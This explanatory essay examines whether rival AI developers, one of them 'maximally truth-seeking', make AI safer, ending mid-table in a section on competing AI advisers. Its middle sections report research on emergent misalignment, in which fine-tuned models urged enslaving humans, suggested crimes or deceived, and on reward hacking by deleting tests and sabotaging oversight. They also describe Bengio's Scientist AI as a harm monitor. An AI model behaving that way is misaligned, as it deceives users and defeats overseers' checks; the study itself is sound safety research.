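# Can competition between AI developers produce a safer outcome if one developer is maximally truth-seeking?

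## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Elon Musk and others at the company xAI have argued that AI is safer when several companies compete to build it than when one dominates. They add that at least one competitor should build an AI that puts truth first, because they expect such an AI to be the safest kind.

The argument is about competition among frontier developers, also called labs, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to compete with them, and its models are called Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

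Two fears motivate the argument. One is that a single company will control AI far more powerful than anyone else's. The other is misalignment, a difference between what an AI or its developer pursues and what users or the public want. A very capable misaligned AI could do great harm even if its owners meant well. Musk proposes competition as the remedy for domination by one company and truth-seeking as the remedy for misalignment. It is unclear whether the two remedies work together.

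### Truth-seeking, truthful, honest

"Truth-seeking" is Musk's term for an AI, or a developer, that puts finding and stating what is true above other aims, including social acceptability. The term combines truthfulness and honesty, but an AI can have one without the other. An AI is truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. A chatbot that repeats errors it learned from an outdated chemistry textbook is honest but not truthful. A chatbot that assures a customer his business will succeed, despite internally estimating that it will fail, is dishonest even if the business succeeds and the assurance happens to be true.

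Musk wants AI to be both truthful and honest. A forum thread, *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, reproduces xAI's summary of its July 2023 launch talk. According to that summary, Musk spoke of minimizing the error between what one thinks is true and what is actually true, which concerns truthfulness. He also promised that xAI would let its AI say what it believes to be true, and warned that teaching an AI to lie is very dangerous. Both of these concern honesty. Progress on one property need not bring progress on the other, because a developer can remove every pressure on an AI to withhold its beliefs and those beliefs can still be false.

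### A counterweight to Google, 2015

The argument that competition makes AI safer is about eight years older than the argument that truth-seeking does. Musk traces the competition argument to his disagreements with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, Musk said that he talked to Page about AI safety while staying at his house, that Page did not care about it, and that Page once called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human.

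Musk responded by founding OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 with Sam Altman and others. Its purpose was to "serve as a counterweight to Google", he wrote in a later tweet that Fortune (2023) reprinted. In a November 2015 email, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that 100 million dollars was too small a figure to announce. He wanted a commitment of 1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

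OpenAI's founders argued at its launch that having many AIs would probably be safer than having a few. They made the case in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander (2015) quotes at length in *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether OpenAI might also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that humans contain villains because most humans are good and act together, and he thought that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. If there were only one AI, vastly more powerful than anything else, and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, he argued, nothing could counteract it. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, reproduces an account of dinner conversations before the launch that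 gives the same reasoning: a large number of competing systems would provide checks and balances on one another. For this reason, Musk wanted OpenAI's code to be open so that many people could build on it.

This version of the argument doesn't require any competitor to be truth-seeking or better than the others. It relies on there being many AIs for protection, and it assumes that most of them, like most people, will be on the right side.

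Alexander, a blogger on science and AI, attacked the argument within days of the launch. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Open publication makes things worse, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's discoveries and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still checking it. Alexander granted that spreading AI widely makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, but he thought neither was likely. He was mainly objecting to open-source release, which goes further than competition between companies that keep their models private, so not all of his objection applies to xAI. His point that the careful competitor is slower does apply, and it needs an answer.

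Musk himself came to think that the experiment had gone wrong. By February 2023 he was describing OpenAI as a closed-source, profit-maximizing company under Microsoft's effective control, a description that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive both contest. In July 2026 he told the editor of *The Economist* that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that OpenAI's founding, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow. This is his interpretation of a single case, and nobody knows how Google would have behaved without OpenAI as a competitor.

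### A third option, 2023 to 2026

Musk added truth-seeking to the argument in April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would start "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to work out what the universe is like. According to the Reuters report in TechCentral, he objected to both existing options, saying that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie" and that Page had not taken safety seriously. He would therefore "try to create a third option", which might be "the best path to safety". He reasoned that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it, according to the summary in Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Weeks earlier, he had signed a public call for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

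In the launch talk that July, Musk combined the two parts of the argument. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, reports Musk's view that the safest AI is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". According to Hagy, Musk wanted to build one because it seemed to him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like cognitive abilities, would arrive whatever he did. He could be a spectator or a participant, and he thought spectators had little influence. He did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". Business Insider's *Elon Musk says people can trust his new AI company* (2023) adds that Musk thinks competition makes companies more honest.

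Kyle Kosic, who had come to xAI from OpenAI, made a similar point during the talk, saying that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). According to xAI's summary, Musk also agreed that the field needs regulatory oversight and accepted a little slowing down if it is for safety, so he did not present competition as a substitute for all regulation.

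Musk increasingly emphasized truth in later statements. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that adherence to truth was the most important property of AI. Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)* quotes his hope that "whatever AI wins, it's a maximum truth seeking AI". In March 2025 he posted that xAI was the only major AI company with an absolute focus on truth, and that "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI". A user then asked Grok whether this was accurate. International Business Times' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments About xAI's Focus* reprinted the chatbot's answer that the remarks were "partly true but exaggerated", since Anthropic and OpenAI also value accuracy. Grok's opinion of its own maker is weak evidence either way.

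Musk gave a fuller defense in February 2026, in an interview with the podcasters John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI must be rigorous about truth to understand the universe, because a deluded one would only think that it understood. He said such an AI would also want to keep humanity around, because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them. He warned that if its makers forced an AI to lie or to hold incompatible axioms, it might "go insane and do terrible things". He told Patel that these were probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying. In October 2026 he said much the same to the biographer Walter Isaacson, according to the Chinese-language version of the conversation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He also repeated his 2023 reasoning that no single person can stop the global contest, so it is better to take part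 and have some means of correcting its course.

### Competing or winning

The 2015 and 2024 statements are in tension. "Many is good" describes a world in which nobody wins and competitors hold one another in check, while "Whatever AI wins" implies that the contest ends. If it does, competitors no longer check one another, and the outcome depends entirely on the winner's character.

The two can perhaps be reconciled. Musk's remark to Fridman does not require xAI to come first. It could express a wish that every developer adopt truth-seeking by the time one of them wins, and a visible competitor might help spread the practice. Two statements he made in July 2026 fit this more generous reading, because someone who cared only about winning would have had little reason to make them. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he conceded Anthropic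 was "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said he would never cut the company off. He also proposed that rivals review one another's models before release, because "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

Musk's remarks to the staff of Cursor in August 2026 are harder to fit with this argument. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, retells a report by the technology news site *The Information* that Musk said AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that this was why SpaceX's AI division had to build it before other companies did. Landymore finds this reasoning absurd, because if nobody can control the AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

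Landymore's account is second-hand and openly hostile, so it is a poor guide to Musk's tone and emphasis. Musk's reasoning is also less absurd than Landymore suggests. Musk had supplied the missing step in February, when he told Patel that humans could not expect to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, but could try to give it the right values. If humans will eventually lose control of an AI that keeps the values it was given, then it matters a great deal who sets those values, and that may be whoever builds it first.

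In the repaired argument, rivals no longer protect anybody. They are developers who might win the race with worse values, so the safest course is to beat them. Any other developer that trusts its own values more than Musk's has the same reason to hurry. Musk's statements therefore contain two arguments, one that safety comes from the balance between competitors and one that it comes from the right competitor winning. Whether *competition* produces a safer outcome is a question about the first argument, though the second keeps coming up.

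### The argument in five premises

Musk has made the argument in tweets, talks and interviews, a piece at a time. Put together, the pieces need something like these five premises:

1. A truth-seeking AI is safer than an AI that its developer has trained toward other aims.
2. The presence of a truth-seeking competitor makes its rivals more honest, or checks them when they go wrong.
3. The market lets a truth-seeking developer survive.
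4. The gains from premises 1 and 2 exceed the harm that one more racer does.
5. The developer that claims the role of truth-seeker fills it.

Musk has said more in support of premise 1 than of any other premise. His view on it is also his most distinctive, because few others say that adherence to truth is the *only* way to build a safe AI, while many people favor competition.

Premise 2 has an "or" in it because the sources offer two mechanisms. In Altman's, from 2015, good AIs stop bad ones by force. Musk's remark that competition makes companies honest seems to rely on embarrassment, since a rival can expose a company that misleads the public. Either mechanism could work without the other. For example, a competitor might expose another company's false safety claims but have no power to stop that company's AI.

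There is hardly any argument for premise 3. Patel pressed Musk on it in February 2026. He put revenue at $20 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and a reported $1 billion for xAI, and asked how xAI would keep pace with rivals spending $50 billion or more on computing. Musk answered that an AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer would open up trillions of dollars in revenue. Any developer could give that answer, because it is about capability, and it doesn't suggest that customers will pay for truth. Musk had objected to calling such companies "labs" and preferred "revenue maximizing corporations". When Collison asked about xAI's own business, Musk acknowledged that "Those GPUs don't pay for themselves", referring to the chips that train the models.

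Premise 4 is a comparison that has to account for the AI race, in which developers benefit from arriving first and taking care slows them down. A new entrant may bring good values, but it also gives every other developer another reason to rush. Musk usually replies that AGI is coming anyway, but even if that is certain, an extra competitor can change when it arrives and how much care developers take on the way. Musk's own judgment that OpenAI sped things up weakens his reply.

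Premise 5 concerns a particular company, and it can be false even if the other four are true. Musk's own testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI casts doubt on it. In April 2026 he told the court that the path to safety was for the people building AGI to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI is itself a for-profit company, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports. By that standard, xAI does not qualify for the role. But Musk could drop the standard, which served his case against OpenAI and has no necessary connection with truth. The behavior of Grok and xAI is a better test of the premise.

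Some of the premises can be false without defeating the whole case for a truth-seeking developer. If premise 1 is false, and a truth-seeking AI is no safer than any other, the developer might still do some good by exposing its rivals' falsehoods. If premise 2 is false, and rivals ignore the truth-seeking developer, its virtues help only if its own AI comes to dominate, so the argument from balance becomes the argument from victory. Premise 4 is the only one that everyone who defends entering the race needs.

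### Three things "one truth-seeking developer" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

A "maximally truth-seeking" developer can mean one whose chatbot gives accurate answers. xAI mostly uses this meaning in its marketing. In February 2026 Musk praised Grok 4.20 for answering "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, after other chatbots had called the matter complex. An xAI spokesperson said the model's goal was to "pursue maximum truth", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. This is a poor example of accuracy because the question is partly legal and partly moral, and a one-word answer to it shows bluntness rather than accuracy.

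It can also mean a company whose AI has truth as its own goal and acts to find out how the universe works. Musk's claims about curiosity and the survival of humanity concern this kind of AI. The goal of learning the truth would not necessarily make an AI truthful toward people. If it pursued that goal single-mindedly enough, it might deceive anyone who tried to prevent an experiment.

Truth-seeking can also mean that a company is candid about risks. Such a company publishes what its safety tests found, admits its accidents and tells the government about dangers it would rather keep quiet. When Musk says that competition makes companies honest, he must mean this kind of honesty. It concerns what managers disclose, so a company could have it while selling a chatbot that flatters its users, or could hide its test results while selling an accurate one.

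The premises rely on different readings of "maximally truth-seeking". Premise 1 requires an AI with truth as its goal. Premise 3 requires a truthful product, because that is what a customer can notice and pay for. Premise 2, where it relies on embarrassment, requires a candid company, or at least a chatbot accurate enough to contradict what other companies say. The argument works only if one developer achieves all of these at once, or if each leads to the others, and Musk has not argued that it does. His March 2025 post moves from a company's focus on truth in the first sentence to how to build a safe AI in the second.

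## Would an AI that seeks the truth be safe?

Musk gave three arguments for premise 1 in his February 2026 interview with Patel. The first two, already mentioned, are that a truth-seeking AI would find humans too interesting to eliminate and that an AI whose makers force it to lie may "go insane". The third is that an AI that does science has to pass the test of physical reality, where deception doesn't work. The arguments are independent, and the one about forced lying has by far the most experimental evidence.

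### Would a curious AI keep humans around?

*Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that Musk said at xAI's launch that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

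Musk explained his reasoning in more detail in 2026. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with this mission would want intelligence to spread and last, because nothing can understand the universe without existing and being curious. He said it would also want to know where humanity is going, which it can only find out if humanity continues. He called Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it has a bunch of rocks.

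Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they have not expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but had chosen to give them protected zones. This comparison is not very reassuring, since the animals have no say in where a protected zone ends. Patel then raised the harder problem that humans may be more interesting to an AI than rocks, but not as interesting as "the thing it could turn us into". The AI can choose among all the things it could build from the same atoms and energy, not just between people and rubble.

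Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that getting rid of humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all of them identical, and that the AI would lose the information humanity contains. This argument assumes that the AI can build only one kind of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that valued variety would not make its robots different from one another. He also notes that Musk changed the AI's goal partway through, from understanding the universe to watching interesting things happen. An AI that only wanted to understand would find humanity's future easiest to predict if humanity stopped changing or no longer existed.

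Alexander, the blogger who criticized OpenAI's founding argument in 2015, doubts that people would benefit much even if Musk is right that an AI would find them more interesting than anything else. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies has seldom helped the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. Even an AI interested in human flourishing would eventually learn all it could about the subject and move on, as scientists have done with colonies of contented rats.

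Alexander also doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Developers shape an AI's behavior with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some actions and penalizes others. If xAI rewarded an AI whenever it acted curiously, the AI might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It would pass every test of curiosity, but many different goals would produce the same behavior. The AI might have learned to seek mathematical complexity, by which measure random noise is more complex than a human being, and once it was powerful enough it might replace people with noise. Alexander grants that every developer faces this problem, whatever its intended goal, but he suspects that the goals closest to curiosity are unusually bad ones to instill by accident.

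Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, discuss truth-seeking AI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It). They write that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else "would be lethal", because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths. Their conclusion depends on the AI valuing truth above everything else. An AI that also cared about people might well leave them alone, but its concern for people, not its truth-seeking, would protect them.

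### True beliefs and good goals

Musk told Patel that an AI cannot discover new physics or invent technology that works unless it is rigorous about truth. Patel accepted that but asked why it would make the AI good. He said Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, but he would not have wanted them to keep gaining power. Musk replied that people stuck in a system do their physics inside it, whatever they believe. As an example, he said the Nazis put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for saying he wanted to go to the moon and not make weapons. Patel answered that von Braun then helped the Nazis.

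Musk may be fair to the physicists in his reply, but he concedes Patel's point. The physicists he describes took care to get the science of rockets right, and they still built rockets for a murderous government. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, such governments were content for physicists to care about whether the rockets flew, as long as someone else chose the targets.

Patel's objection is a version of the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A doctor and a poisoner can both know what dose of a drug is fatal but want different outcomes. Learning more chemistry would make both of them better at what they do, but it would not change the poisoner's goal.

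Some philosophers reject this because they hold that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If they are right, an AI that pursued truth far enough would learn how it ought to treat people and would treat them that way. Musk does not argue this, though it would support his case better than the claim that humans are interesting. Alexander similarly hopes for an AI that could notice contradictions in its own moral principles, as people eventually did with slavery. But he thinks its makers would have to start it off with mostly good principles, which truth-seeking would then improve.

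The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not show that a truth-seeking AI is likely to be bad. Training that makes an AI careful about truth might also tend to make it decent. Musk made a similar point when he replied to Patel that he was offering probabilities and that trying was better than not trying.

This is a sensible reply to someone who demands a guarantee, but there are alternatives to Musk's plan besides doing nothing. Astral Codex Ten recommends an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and could order it to stop if it started vivisecting people. The owner of an AI that is curious by nature gives up that power at the beginning. Musk objects to giving an AI fixed morals because somebody has to decide whose morals they are. This is a real objection, but as Alexander says, a person who chooses curiosity as the AI's goal has also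 decided for everyone else, and can't take the decision back.

### HAL, and teaching an AI to lie

Musk takes his second argument from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew. He told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and orders not to let them learn what it was, so HAL concluded that it had to deliver them dead. His lesson is "don't make the AI lie", and he thinks developers break this rule when they train an AI to be politically correct.

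Zvi Mowshowitz reads HAL as an AI that does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. Musk's summary of the plot fits this reading at least as well as it fits Musk's own, since a perfectly honest computer given two badly drafted orders could reason its way to the same murders. Experiments can test whether lying is bad for an AI without settling what the film means. Researchers have trained AI models to give false answers and observed the effects.

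In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model on bad behavior in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. Afterward the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at about 20 percent, up from a baseline of zero.

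Betley's team also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes, presenting the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so its cause was not only the flaws but also what the model could infer about why someone would write code like that.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behavior. The copies trained on wrong answers all became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, a copy trained on wrong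 advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. About 200 good examples were enough to undo the damage in the model that had learned to write insecure code.

Misalignment in these experiments means malicious or illegal suggestions. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured dishonesty directly, by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model deceived in 27 percent of cases before further training, 34 percent after training on badly wrong medical answers, and 22 percent after training on correct ones. Part of the gap between the two trained versions therefore came from the correct answers making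 the model more honest. The results for insecure code were less regular, and subtle flaws did more harm than severe ones. In another test, making 1 percent of the training data bad lowered a small Qwen model's honesty score by 25 percent and Llama's by 8 percent.

Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so none of this isolates the effect of lying. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating it. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on wrong but harmless answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five grades of wrongness. For example, if the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, "Madrid" is mildly wrong and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" is very wrong. They also measured how strongly the model disbelieved the answers, using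 the probabilities it gave to right and wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

In arithmetic, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 percent after training on the wildest. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model had disbelieved what it was trained to say, the more misaligned it became. The model also continued to disbelieve the errors after training. It gave wrong answers in its own words but still preferred the true ones on multiple-choice questions. This gap between what the model says and what it believes is very close to the condition Musk warned about.

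The team then taught Qwen single falsehoods about 12 real events and facts, using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Both sets taught Qwen to state the falsehood, but the story-based answers mostly got Qwen to believe it too, and they caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on the first set, those that believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions after leaving out one outlier.

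### How far the experiments support Musk

The 60 percent figure may not be typical. It comes from absurd errors that no company would put in its training data on purpose. Wang and colleagues found no such steep rise. In their experiments, subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, although this may partly reflect their scoring, which excluded absurd replies as incoherent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used one fine-tuning method on models from two families, and did not test models that reason before answering.

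Training on material that isn't false can also set off the effect. In *Position*, a critique of research in this area, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and then on toilet humor. About 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned in the first case and 4.5 percent in the second. One of the taste datasets included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is unusual but not dishonest. In the same critique, the share of misaligned answers in a single batch ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which AI model graded them and which cutoff the researchers used. A result of 4 percent after training on mild arithmetic errors could therefore be noise, but one of 60 percent could not.

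Researchers also disagree about why the misalignment spreads. One explanation is that a model learns from many human characters, including villains, and that training on bad answers makes it more likely to act like a villain. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona", and o3-mini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that suppressing a set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero in a Qwen model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the whole character changes. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers tended to be less evil when the question was further from the training examples in the original model's representations,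 with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Changing only the format of the examples, such as from advice to code, cut the effect by about half. If they are right, teaching an AI to lie about one topic would mostly make its answers worse on topics that the model treats as similar.

Musk raised a worry in 2023 that resembles the villain explanation. He said that an AI that learns to be good also learns how to be the reverse, which people online call the Waluigi effect, after a Nintendo character's evil double. Alexander replied at the time that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and had not produced a Nazi. The persona studies suggest that a bad character is available inside an ordinary model. But the researchers brought it out by training on bad answers or by tampering with the network, and the copies of GPT-4o trained on correct answers stayed well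 behaved.

So Musk is right that teaching an AI to assert what it does not believe can damage it in ways that its developer did not intend. It is less clear how much of what he calls political correctness involves doing this. A chatbot that declines to answer, or calls a question complicated, may not be asserting anything it disbelieves. HAL was ordered to keep a secret, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training a model to withhold information, which they expect may have different effects. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* describes a practice that fits better. Companies train chatbots to deny that they have preferences, and the paper argues that if this misrepresents what is going on inside the chatbots, the dishonesty should spread to other subjects. This is a plausible prediction from Betley's result. It would apply equally to a chatbot trained to make politically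 *incorrect* claims that it does not believe.

The experiment with the 12 falsehoods creates a further difficulty for premise 1, because Qwen was less misaligned when it came to believe the false claim. A developer could therefore obey "don't make the AI lie" by indoctrinating the AI so thoroughly that it sincerely repeats falsehoods. Such an AI would be honest, but it would not be truthful or truth-seeking. The evidence supports making an AI's statements match its beliefs, which falls well short of Musk's claim that pursuing the truth makes an AI safe.

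### Can physical reality keep an AI honest?

Patel accepted the point about HAL but thought it missed most of the problem. He said little of the computing power used in training concerns politics. Most goes into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where an automatic verifier rewards the AI for a solution. The AI can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for instance by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass. People can catch this now, but when an AI designs a rocket engine that no engineer fully understands, they may not be able to tell that it is lying about the design.

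Musk answered, "Reality is the best verifier". A rocket with a design mistake, for example, blows up. He expects developers to increasingly train AI by testing its inventions against the laws of physics, which he considers the one thing an AI cannot fool. Patel agreed but said an AI could still "fool our ability to tell what it did with reality".

A test firing shows whether the engine works, but not whether the AI described it accurately to the engineers or included something in the design that they did not ask for. An AI that was right about physics but dishonest with people would pass, and it would be more dangerous than one that was wrong about physics. Code can also be checked with pass-or-fail tests, yet when Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, though no broad misalignment. Some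 questions also can't be settled by testing in time. For example, the only conclusive experiment on whether a superintelligence would spare humanity is to build one.

Musk replied that humans get fooled by other humans all the time, which is true but hardly a reason to add a more capable deceiver. He then made a more practical suggestion: building "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin inside the network. He praised Anthropic's work on this and said that xAI was working on it too. Such tools could help a great deal, but they would help with an AI that had any goal, so they are not a reason to prefer one that seeks the truth.

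### An AI that predicts and wants nothing

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has proposed a more careful way to base AI safety on truth-seeking. He thinks combining great intelligence with goals is dangerous, so he would build a highly intelligent system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system "Scientist AI". It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

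A curious agent and a Scientist AI would respond differently to the question of how fast a new virus would spread. The curious agent has a reason to act because it wants to know the answer. It might ask for laboratory data, and if knowledge were its only goal, it might release the virus and watch. Bengio's design for a Scientist AI would remove that reason to act, starting with the training data. An ordinary chatbot learns to continue text as a person would, including lies and errors. To address this, Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* proposes a "truthification pipeline", which rewrites the data so that verified facts have one form and people's claims have another. For example, "The virus is harmless" becomes a record that somebody said so. The system then has to explain why they said it, and a user can ask how likely the statement is to be true rather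 than what a person would say.

The two systems also learn from different rewards. A reinforcement-learning agent earns its reward from what happens after it acts, so it learns to make things happen. The Scientist AI's training target is a set of probabilities that its data already determine, and it cannot get closer to the target by changing the world. To answer a question, it consults every theory it has and gives each one weight according to how well the data support it:

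P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its support. Suppose one theory has 70 percent support and gives the virus a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, while a rival theory has 30 percent support and gives it a 20 percent chance. The system would estimate the risk at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 percent. An AI that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 1 percent and be dangerously overconfident.

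A prediction can also change what it predicts. An election forecast may sway voters, and an AI rewarded when its forecasts come true could learn to sway them deliberately. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. If more evidence would help, the system can calculate which experiment would be most informative and let people decide whether to run it.

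The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the system would block it if that probability is above a limit that people have set. This use matters most for Musk's argument because it would let a truthful AI make its rivals safer without having to beat them.

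Musk and Bengio agree that an AI should say what it believes. But Musk wants an AI that cares about the truth, while Bengio thinks the danger comes from an AI caring about anything. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build that system, applies this concern to ordinary chatbots too. It argues that training a chatbot to please people teaches it to care about the effects of its words, which leads to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to goals that nobody intended.

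In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for the design. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguishes an AI that honestly predicts what agents will do from an AI that is itself an agent and chooses its predictions for their effects. The first kind can describe a liar's plans in detail without having plans of its own. Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold some of what it knows, but he argues that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. He also argues that predictors with hidden goals take up an exponentially small volume of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This argument assumes that training does not favor agents. If it does, it can produce one even though they are rare. Bengio's fixed training target is meant to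 remove any such bias, but a proof about an ideal predictor cannot show that a real network, trained on limited data, is free of it.

Other critics ask how much such a system would have to know. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's 2025 proposal does not explicitly define what its world model would cover. To block every harmful action, a guardrail would have to predict both physical events and human society, and nobody has a theory of society nearly as reliable as the laws of motion.

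The most common practical objection has been that customers want agents that act for them, while a Scientist AI only answers questions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio now believes he can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. Bengio also says that it need not cost more than current designs and might be more capable. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and expect it to arrive too late to matter. LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Its funding was less than a thousandth of the $50 billion that Patel said xAI's rivals were spending on computing.

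## Can competing AIs keep one another honest?

Premise 2 holds that a truth-seeking competitor makes its rivals more honest, or checks them when they go wrong. Since at least the 1980s, economists have asked when people who stand to gain from a decision will tell the decision-maker the truth. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) applies economists' methods to AI and offers the best theoretical support for the premise. It proves that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI.

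### Two biased advisers

One of their illustrations is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose companies A and B each sell a drug for the same illness, and each sponsors an AI that can tell from a patient's records which drug would work better. The doctor gets 10 points for prescribing the better drug and 0 for the other. Each AI gets the same points as the doctor, plus 6 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug or minus 6 if she prescribes the rival's.

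| Better drug | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | A's AI | B's AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
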